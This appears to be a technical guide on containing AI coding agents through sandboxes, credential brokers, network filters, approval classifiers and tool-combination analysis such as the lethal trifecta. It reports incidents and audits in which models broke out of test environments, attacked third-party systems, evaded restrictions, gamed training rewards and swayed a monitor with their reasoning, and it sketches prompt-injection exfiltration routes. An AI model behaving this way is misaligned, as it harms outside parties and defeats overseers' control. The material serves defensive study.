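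The extra control requires more configuration. Some programs ignore proxy settings, so a firewall has to redirect or reject traffic that would bypass the proxy. In Vercel's system, a rule that selects certain requests for special handling doesn't block the others, so an operator who wants them blocked has to add a final rule that rejects them.

The filter can also have flaws. Anthropic found that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software held up well, but the proxy it had built itself failed. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported on October 13 that the security startup AIR had found a network-filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let agents send data outside approved networks. According to AIR, Vercel was still working out how to fix it.

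Even a working proxy may miss a leak. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, a trusted program that decides on each request and carries it out. Commey tested it against 74 attacks, assuming the attacker already controlled the agent. With a tool allowlist alone, 66 attacks succeeded. Adding the kind of command sandbox that coding agents commonly use reduced this to 56. With the broker, only two did.

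Both of those attacks disguised a secret in traffic to an approved destination. The broker searched outgoing requests for known credential formats, which a disguised secret doesn't match. In Lampson's terms, the secret left through a legitimate channel. The broker also held 14 attacks for a person to decide on, and since users approve most prompts, counting all 14 as stopped would be generous. Commey designed both the broker and the test suite, so the results are better evidence of how the designs differ than of how often real attacks would succeed. The protection also interfered with ordinary work, as the broker completed only four of seven ordinary workflows.

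### Credentials

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. Someone who steals the key can keep using it long after the sandbox has stopped. Yet *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to put keys in unencrypted environment variables. A program normally passes these named settings to every program it starts, so a repository's tests could read the keys.

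A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox and uses it on the agent's behalf:

1. The operator gives the key to the broker and sets rules for which service, and which kinds of request, may use it.
2. The agent sends a request without the key.
3. The broker checks the request against the rules.
4. If the rules permit the request, the broker adds the key and sends the request to the service over an encrypted connection.
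5. The service checks the key and replies. The broker records the request and passes the reply to the agent.

Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code recommends this arrangement. For most services, the broker has to decrypt the agent's traffic to add the key, just as a filtering proxy decrypts traffic to inspect it. Alternatively, the operator can give the agent a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request.

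The healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* runs the broker in a second container beside each agent's. An earlier audit had found keys in startup scripts, shared folders and settings files that any user on the machine could read. With this setup, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker but cannot get the keys.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a similar design. Code in the sandbox sent a request to GitHub without a key, and GitHub answered as if to a logged-in user. The researchers then searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations and found no secret. This supports the claim that the broker can authenticate a request without putting the key in those places, but it doesn't show whether hostile code could misuse the broker.

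If the key can delete repositories and the broker's rules allow deletion, a hijacked agent can delete repositories without learning the key. Docker Sandboxes have a similar problem because, by default, they give the sandbox access to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds keys for logging in to other machines. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the private keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to log in or sign data with them. A hostile test could therefore act as the developer on any machine that accepts those keys and that the network rules let it reach.

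The broker's rules therefore need to be narrower than the key's own permissions. A reviewing agent might be allowed to read one repository but not to change it or list the others. The broker should also refuse requests that make a service issue new keys, because the reply would bring a usable secret into the sandbox. Jin and colleagues propose granting a specific action instead of a key. They describe a prototype and an evaluation plan but don't yet give results.

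It also helps to limit how long permissions last and whether they can be reused. Claude Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. In Commey's system, a person's approval covers one request on one file or other resource, expires after a while, and works only once, which avoids the problem with standing approvals.

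### Files

Docker offers three ways to give an agent files:

- With no shared folder, the agent works only in the sandbox's own file system.
- With a direct mount, the agent reads and writes the user's actual folder, and its changes appear on the host immediately.
- In clone mode, the sandbox gets a read-only view of the repository, and the agent edits a private copy. Its edits reach the host only when the user fetches them, and they join the user's own work only after a further step.

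Clone mode stops the agent from changing the user's repository but not from reading it. The read-only view includes files that Git, the software that tracks a project's changes, is set to ignore. Developers often keep passwords in these files. Anthropic's guide suggests copying only the source files the agent needs, which also works for the repository review.

Claude Cowork adds a mode in which the agent can read and write files but not delete them. This would protect against the agent mistakenly deleting a folder that looks like leftover build output, but it may protect less against the agent overwriting a file with something useless.

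Files that come back from a sandbox can be more dangerous than they look, because project folders often contain instructions that editors, build tools and Git run automatically. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that agents in four popular coding tools could cause actions outside their sandboxes, in most cases by writing files that trusted programs on the host later used.

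Docker advises users to review files from a sandbox as they would review changes from an untrusted contributor, before building the project or opening it in an editor. Some files that need review don't appear in Git's usual diff, so the user has to check them separately. Clone mode keeps the agent's Git settings separate from the host's, but the user still has to check the source and build files before running them.

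Programs in a local Docker sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard. Docker recommends that users who have run untrusted code check the clipboard's contents before pasting.

### Services shared with other workloads

A sandbox may also have access to services that other programs use, such as a company's package store or a database. An operator who allowlists such a service usually thinks about what data could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that a workload could also take over the service and use its connections, as an OpenAI model did with a package service during an internal test. A package store often has broad internet access because it fetches software from public registries, so code that takes control of it can reach the internet even though the sandbox's rules forbid direct access.

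GitLab recommends blocking functions that an ordinary download never uses, such as administration and renewing access tokens. The store should be able to contact only the registries it serves. Its normal traffic is mostly short connections and small downloads, so an operator has a good chance of noticing large outgoing transfers or repeated requests for packages that don't exist. GitLab also suggests protecting any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the public internet.

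Shared services can also let one sandbox affect another. If every job can write to the same package store, one job can change what the next one installs. Giving jobs read-only access prevents this unless the store has a flaw.

The host's container service needs particular care because it can start programs with access to the host, so Docker gives each microVM a separate one. Local tools that the user attaches through MCP can still bypass this separation because they run on the host, and any container they start uses the host's service. Anthropic also moved Claude Cowork's local MCP tools outside the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with programs on the host. It treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install, so the user or administrator has to judge each one.

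### Limits on time, memory and spending

A program can do damage without stealing or changing any data. A faulty test might start copies of itself until the machine stops responding, and an agent stuck in a loop might keep calling a paid service all night.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can end a command that requests too much memory, refuse to start new processes beyond a set number, and reduce a command's processor use by repeatedly pausing and resuming it. One of its storage options also limits disk space. The harness or host can stop a command after a fixed period, which also limits how long a hijacked agent can misuse a broker. A time limit for each command is often more useful than one for the whole task, because a long task may be legitimate while a ten-hour test run probably isn't.

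Spending is harder to limit. The broker in *Caging the Agents* restricts how often the agent can make requests and how much data each can carry. But if a broker allows 60 requests a minute and each costs up to five cents, the agent could still spend $180 an hour. To cap the bill, the broker or the paid service has to add up the cost and refuse further requests once the budget is gone.

A size limit has similar weaknesses. If each request can carry one megabyte, 60 requests a minute can move 3.6 gigabytes an hour. The limit might prevent the theft of a large database in a short session, but a password fits in one small request.

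### Disposal after each task

Deleting the sandbox after each task removes any programs or altered files that an attacker left there, so they can't affect the next task. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container whose file system lasts for one session. Docker Sandboxes keep their files across restarts until the user removes the sandbox. If a user reviews several repositories in the same sandbox, code from the first could interfere with the review of the second. A container's working files can also be kept in memory, so that they disappear automatically when it stops.

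Disposing of the sandbox helps less if the agent carries information into later sessions. Coding agents often save notes and standing instructions in files for this purpose. Anthropic warns that an instruction injected into any of these files will come back each time the agent starts. The developer could avoid this by giving the reviewing agent no lasting memory, but would then have to explain the company's review rules each time.

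Logs should outlast the sandbox, because an operator who deletes it without saving them may never find out what happened inside. The isolation that contains an agent also prevents security software on the host from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork raised this problem with Anthropic. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but acknowledges that they don't replace live monitoring.

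### An agent that has to install a package

Suppose the agent reviewing the unfamiliar repository has to install a software package before it can run the tests. It starts in a microVM with a copy of the repository, but no credentials and no access to the network or the developer's own files. The host limits its time and memory. Hostile code in the repository can waste that time and memory and print misleading text for the agent to read, but it can do little else.

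Each permission in the table makes some part of the job easier and exposes something new.

| Permission | What it makes possible | What it newly exposes | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact a public package registry | Installing open-source packages | Another stranger's code enters the sandbox, and requests to the registry can carry data out | Allow only downloads, through a filtering proxy |
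| Use a key for a private registry | Installing the company's own packages | Hostile code can read the key and every package it covers | Have a broker add the key, and only for the package the tests need |
| Contact the company's shared package store | Reusing packages the company has already downloaded | A flaw in the store could expose its internet connection and other jobs | Give read-only access and restrict the store's own connections |
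| Write to the developer's project folder | Keeping the installed package and changed settings | Programs on the host may later run the changed files | Use a private copy and review changes before keeping them |
| Keep network access during the tests | Running tests that need an outside service | The repository's code can send out data from the sandbox while it runs | Close the network before the tests, or allow one destination |

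The risk of one permission also depends on the others. Contacting the public registry exposes little confidential data while the sandbox holds only public code. Once the agent has installed a private package, the same connection could leak the company's source code. The developer should reconsider the network rules whenever anything confidential enters the sandbox.

Limiting network access to the stages that need it can reduce the exposure. Wang and Zheng note that installing a package needs network access that the later tests shouldn't keep. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can switch to a stricter policy between stages, and it closes every connection that programs opened under the old policy before the next stage begins. Otherwise, a program that the installation left running could keep using its connection during the tests.

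Installation still needs attention because many packages run their own code as they install. A stricter procedure is to download the package, close the network, and then install it. Packages that try to fetch more files during installation will fail, and the developer can then check what else is in the sandbox before deciding whether to allow the extra download.

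## Why is telling a model not to act different from making it unable to?

The developer could write "do not use the network while the tests run" in the prompt instead of closing the network before the tests. That is quicker and would usually have the same result, but the two controls work very differently.

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on all the text in the prompt. An instruction is part of that text, so it can make a tool call much less likely but not impossible. The README, the output of earlier commands and the model's own previous steps are also in the prompt and affect the probabilities too. Enforcement happens after the model has chosen an action. If network access is blocked, the connection fails whether the model overlooked the instruction, misread it or followed someone else's instead.

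The instruction also has no effect on the repository's tests, which are an ordinary program that doesn't take the prompt as input. If the tests open a connection, data can leave even though the model did exactly as the developer asked. A closed network blocks connections from both the agent and the tests.

Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, separate a "probabilistic execution plane", where the model generates text, from a "deterministic control plane", where ordinary software manages what happens. A deterministic control can still be wrong, since a firewall with a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. Some controls fall between the two planes. For example, a classifier that approves commands is outside the agent's model but may itself be a language model.

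### System prompts

A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before the user's request. It is easy to write and can express instructions that no kernel rule can, such as "ask before deleting anything a colleague might need".

Some of the best evidence that system prompts can restrain agents comes from OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which its agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during exercises in exploiting software flaws. In preliminary experiments, Codex's production harness and system prompt could cut this rate to less than 1% of the baseline, which used the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models.

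That is a large reduction, but a relative one. If the models had compromised outside infrastructure in half of the baseline runs, a drop to 1% of that rate would still leave one run in 200. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed. OpenAI also says only that the rate "can" drop this far, so the effect may be smaller in other conditions.

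Instructions can also lose their influence as a session goes on. In its September 2026 assessment of four incidents, Anthropic replayed parts of a session in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. It tested the effect of adding a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message came last in the prompt, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, and to 40% when three turns did.

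This fading matters because a system prompt comes at the start of a session that may last hundreds of turns. However, the replays began after the model had been misbehaving for some time, so an instruction might last longer in a session that starts well.

The content of the message matters too. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted against a real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner saying access wasn't permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

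In a third case, Anthropic told an internal research model that it could end a task without penalty if it believed the task had become impossible. The model then stopped in every replay within four turns of losing its target. People who write system prompts should therefore say what the agent may not touch and give it an acceptable way to stop.

### What a small failure rate adds up to

Suppose that each run of an agent has the same probability, p, of including a forbidden action, and that the runs are independent. The probability that one run goes well is 1 − p, and the probability that all n runs go well is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one forbidden action is therefore:

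1 − (1 − p)^n

The values below for p, the probability of a forbidden action in a single run, are illustrative. If p is 0.01, the probability of at least one forbidden action in 1,000 runs is about 99.996%. If better instructions reduce p to 0.0001, that probability falls to about 9.5%, but over 10,000 runs it is still about 63%.

The improvement is worthwhile because it reduces the expected number of failures in 1,000 runs from ten to 0.1. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the action. A developer might accept a 9.5% chance of losing a test folder but not the same chance of publishing a customer database.

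Real runs aren't independent, because they share a model, a prompt and often a codebase. If one unusual situation triggers most of the failures, many batches of runs will have none and a few will have several. An attacker who finds text that causes a failure can also reuse it.

To estimate how likely a model was to stop an attack, Anthropic replayed an internal research model's session from the point where the model had recognized a real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It would probably stop eventually if its decisions were fairly independent, but it might continue indefinitely if they were closely correlated. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

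The formula also shows how little a test with no successful attacks can prove. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a success rate as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, 1,000 similar attempts would have a 98% chance of including at least one success. Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 720 attempts as independent when they came from only 72 scenarios.

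Enforced limits fail differently from instructions. A correct kernel rule blocks every attempt, but a rule with a gap fails whenever someone uses the gap. More runs matter mainly because they give agents and attackers more chances to find it.

### Trained refusals

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests and respect boundaries. This training changes the model itself, so its effect doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt. But it only makes this behavior more likely, and it may not carry over to situations unlike those in training. The models in the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July had their usual safety training, but not the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released products.

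Training choices can also weaken a model's tendency to leave obstacles alone. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving a legitimate obstacle alone. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks removing those tasks was a mistake.

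In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training an intermediate version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of alignment tasks. It then measured how readily the model argued its way around evidence or rules, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The further-trained version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training can therefore improve this behaviour considerably, but a customer who upgrades to a new model cannot directly see how it was trained.

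Training can reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI found that one of its research models probed infrastructure outside its tasks more often as training went on. In some training tasks, the intended solution did not work, and the model received a reward for finding another way.

### When the prompt says there is no internet

The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment all happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. Every prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and nothing blocked that access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

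The false statement may have made things worse, because a model with reason to believe that its environment is sealed also has reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from its incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

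Correcting the model's view of the situation wasn't enough to change what it did. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Mythos 5 dropped its original plan only when it was told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

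Anthropic then built new tests, because a few transcripts weren't enough to tell how often a model behaves this way. An automated auditor created a fictional environment with a realistic simulated internet and set a capture-the-flag task whose only solution was outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The table's 82% for Mythos 5 comes from 150 runs.

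A separate set of tests gave the model software engineering, data and system administration tasks that it couldn't complete without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
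| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These figures don't predict how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the auditor actively tried to bring out bad behaviour and nobody knows how often users set similarly impossible tasks. In every harmful run of the security exercise, the model also expressed a correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Still, comparing the columns shows that a model's good record with one kind of boundary is weak evidence about how it will treat another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises.

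### Classifiers that approve commands

An approval classifier reviews an action after the agent proposes it and before the harness carries it out. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's auto mode, file reads, searches and edits within the project folder skip this review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

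The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Leaving out the results keeps most injected text away from the classifier, and without the explanations the agent can't persuade it.

Results from a different monitor show why that second precaution matters. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% after Anthropic removed the reasoning.

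Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overstepping ones. Adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overstepping actions missed to 17%, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

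In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Such errors are hard to remove because users rarely spell out everything they would allow.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research. In their tests with synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default. OpenAI offers a similar "auto-review" mode in Codex, in which another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run tested.

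A classifier's performance can vary greatly between incidents. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the one involving the internal research model. That session looked much like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action.

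Anthropic built a stricter classifier for its own test environments that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task leaves the agent no chance to look for another route, but would be impractical for everyday coding. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 harmless actions to review would have about a 55% chance of ending early, if the errors were independent.

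Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original launch announcement, recommended using the mode in an isolated environment, which is sensible even with a better classifier. In the repository review, the default rules treat running code from an outside repository as a reason to block the command. The classifier may allow the command if the developer has clearly asked to run the tests, but it doesn't review each file that the tests then open.

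### Human approval

Anthropic's March 2026 article on auto mode reported that people approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. Both figures include harmless requests, so neither measures how often people approve dangerous actions.

Anthropic tested attentiveness more directly in a study of 1,053 paid testers. While the testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

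These results are good evidence that repeated prompts wear people down. Developers at work may do better than the 13.6% figure suggests, because the testers weren't using their own code or machines and so had less to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from who used each mode and for what tasks.

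Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but a plan at least gives the user a meaningful decision to make. An operator could use human attention better by asking for approval only at a few important steps, such as publishing a package, and leaving routine commands to the sandbox.

Many users remove the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing anything run with Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

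### Operating-system limits and the gap between check and use

The kernel enforces operating-system limits at the moment of each request, without depending on anyone's attention or on a judgment about what the user wanted. Most of the other controls run their checks earlier, so what they checked can change before it is used. This is the same kind of time-of-check-to-time-of-use race that Sandlock's supervisor has to avoid.

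An approval prompt can also fail to protect users if the product acts before they answer. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a repository when they open it. Rashidi describes a flaw in versions before 1.0.111 that could let code from an untrusted project run before the user had accepted. Another flaw, in how Claude Code loaded projects, let a malicious repository extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed trust. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

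A denylist blocks commands that match forbidden patterns, but a different command can have the same harmful effect without matching any of them. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 command denylists published on GitHub, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. Instructions to a model cover more phrasings of a command than a denylist does, but they don't block any of them.

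Sandlock closes the gap between check and use for files and network addresses. An approval system could do the same for programs by recording exactly which version the user approved and requiring a new approval if anything changes. This would ensure that only the approved version runs, though that version could still be unsafe.

### Agents that work around a restriction

A restriction that covers only some routes can work like an instruction, because it signals that the agent shouldn't do something but leaves a way to do it. Some cases in Anthropic's October report fit this description, such as Claude's use of link-shortening services. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

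The server had a flaw that its owner could fix. The form is harder to protect because a public website may have to accept forms from strangers, so its owner can't easily tell which submissions are legitimate. The agent's operator is in a better position to prevent unwanted submissions, for example by allowing the agent to read pages but not send forms.

Some of the cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Anthropic considers the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier security incidents.

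*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside sites from those evaluations even if the next model is no better at respecting restrictions. But Anthropic will learn less from the evaluations about how a model behaves on the live web, where customers will use it.

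### Where enforcement falls short

Enforcement depends on people setting the right rules. The capture-the-flag incidents happened because somebody had misconfigured a network boundary. A misconfiguration can also stop an agent from doing the right thing. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the same session it broke into a third party's system.

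Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the papers he reviewed assumed an honest policy author, and none dealt with mistakes in writing the policy. Rules that were right at first can also become wrong. OpenAI notes that seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to create a gap. It recommends repeatedly testing whether the most important limits still hold and using several independent controls for each purpose.

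Adding a sandbox to an instruction helps much more if the two fail independently. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in one run out of 10,000, and the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, the action succeeds in one run out of a million. If the agent attempts the action because it has found the gap in the sandbox, the sandbox adds almost no protection. Two controls failed for the same reason when the monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulated environment.

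Even a correct rule can permit a harmful action. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless-looking actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the access-control papers he reviewed addressed this problem. If the developer lets the reviewing agent edit the repository, the sandbox will allow it to rewrite a file carelessly as well as correct it. A narrower permission could protect files that the agent never needs to change. For the others, the developer has to rely on clear instructions and on checking the edits before using them.

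## How can harmless tools combine into an exploitable path?

Most of the limits described so far apply to one action at a time, but an agent can also do harm through a series of permitted actions. Suppose the developer gives the reviewing agent one tool that reads the company's private documentation and another that posts comments on public repositories. A security team that checks each tool separately will find that the first can't send anything out and the second holds nothing confidential, but an agent with both tools can publish the documentation.

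*AGATE* (2026), which proposes a runtime defence for agents, calls it a "compositional attack" when an attacker spreads harm over several operations, such as reading a file, changing a setting and forwarding a message. Each operation can be legitimate on its own. Whether the combination crosses a protected boundary depends on the order of the operations, their details and who authorized them. Checking permission for each tool call doesn't solve this problem because, as *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) explains, the check determines only whether a single call satisfies the policy that applies at that moment. For example, a policy that allows comments would allow a comment that contains a private document.

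### Tools as points and data flows as arrows

A reviewer can look for dangerous combinations by drawing each tool as a point, with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output can affect what the second does. The output might become the second tool's input or lead the model to call the second tool in a particular way. An exploitable path is a route along these arrows from material an outsider controls to a secret or a consequential action, such as publishing a package. To steal the secret, the outsider also needs a route that carries it back out.

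A reviewer who checks tools one at a time examines none of the ways they could combine. Each of n tools could pass data to each of the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so five tools have 20 pairs and 20 tools have 380. The order matters because data flowing from private files into public posts is a leak, while the reverse is a different problem. With 20 tools, there are also 6,840 possible routes through three different tools.

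Only some pairs of tools are connected. A tool that reports the time, for example, takes no input from the others. But a typical harness puts every tool's output into one prompt, so any tool that returns text written by an outsider, including a scanner that quotes the code it examined, can influence every later call unless something outside the model prevents it.

A program can search even a large drawing for dangerous routes in a moment, but getting the arrows right is harder. *AGATE* describes the harness as the natural place to enforce limits, since every action the model requests passes through it, but the harness may not detect what other programs and remote services do afterwards. Willison describes how Microsoft's office agent, Copilot Cowork, could email its own user without approval. This looks harmless, but the program that displayed the emails loaded images from outside websites,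 so data could leave when the user opened a message. A drawing that showed only the agent's tools would have left out the arrow from the email program to those websites.

### An example with three tools

Suppose an agent answers questions from the public about a software project. It has one tool that reads public messages, one that reads private files and one that posts public replies. An outsider can write anything in a message, and the operator wants to keep the files secret.

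Three of the agent's connections matter here. A message can affect which file the agent opens, a file's contents can end up in a reply, and a message can affect what the reply contains. The table shows what happens if the operator removes only one of them.

| Connection removed | Can private text still reach a public reply? | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to files | Yes, if the agent has already opened a file for another reason | Looking up a file because somebody asked about it |
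| Messages to replies | Yes, because a message can still determine which file the agent opens before it posts | Answering what the person asked |
| Files to replies | No | Using private files in its answers |

Removing the connection from private files to replies breaks the path. The operator could do this by running two separate agents, one that reads messages and posts replies and another that reads private files but can't post. If the two shared a memory or a working folder, the connection would return. Telling a single agent to keep the files private would leave the connection in place.

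This assumes the message tool only fetches new messages. If the agent could also give it a search term or a web address, the request itself could carry private text to an outside server, and the operator would have to draw another arrow.

The cut also protects only the files. Messages still affect the agent's replies, so an outsider could get the agent to post something false or offensive in the project's name.

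### The confused deputy

Programs combined permissions in dangerous ways long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operating system let the compiler write to its own folder so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

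Hardy argues that the compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Blocking the billing file by name wouldn't have protected the folder's other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. By the time Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

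Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability that let the compiler write to it.

An agent is a similar deputy, because it uses the developer's authority while working on text that a stranger may have written. A credential broker can become one too if it uses its key for any request the agent sends. The agent's position is worse than the compiler's because a model receives its user's request and the stranger's text in one prompt. The compiler handled statistics and debugging output in separate code, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each.

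Capabilities would stop a stranger from using someone else's permission to open a file. They wouldn't stop every leak in the three-tool example. There, the operator deliberately gave the agent permission both to read private files and to post, so the agent can publish a secret using only calls it is authorized to make.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for combinations of this kind. An agent is open to data theft if it has all three of the following:

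- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

In the three-tool example, each capability comes from a separate tool, but some products combine all three in one tool. Willison cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues written by strangers, read private repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes that other people can see). A reviewer therefore has to look at what each function of a tool can do.

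Willison thinks that removing one of the three is the only reliable defence, and that external communication is usually the easiest. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still reach the model and make its answer wrong.

A partial limit on an agent's communication can still let data leak. Claude's web-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, addresses that a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. Because the tool could follow those links, the author of a hostile page could influence which addresses Claude visited next. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used this weakness to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability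 to follow links on pages it has opened.

Some developers think a good enough classifier makes the trifecta manageable. After Anthropic published its prompt-injection results for auto mode, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, suggested that "defeating the lethal trifecta" would have been a better title for the announcement. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to deny the agent access to harmful data and tools. Removing access is safer when a leak would be serious, because a new attack can't make the agent use a connection it doesn't have.

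The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent without access to private data can still delete a shared folder or send spam if an outsider's text leads it to do so.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third condition to include such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

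- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent should not run without human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to control through a spam message. The developer could let the assistant read email only from trusted senders (removing A), give it no private data (removing B), or make it ask before writing to untrusted recipients (removing C).

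The agent reviewing the unfamiliar repository can't give up A, because reading a stranger's code is its job. Under the rule, it could also read the company's private code or post its findings publicly, but it shouldn't do both unsupervised.

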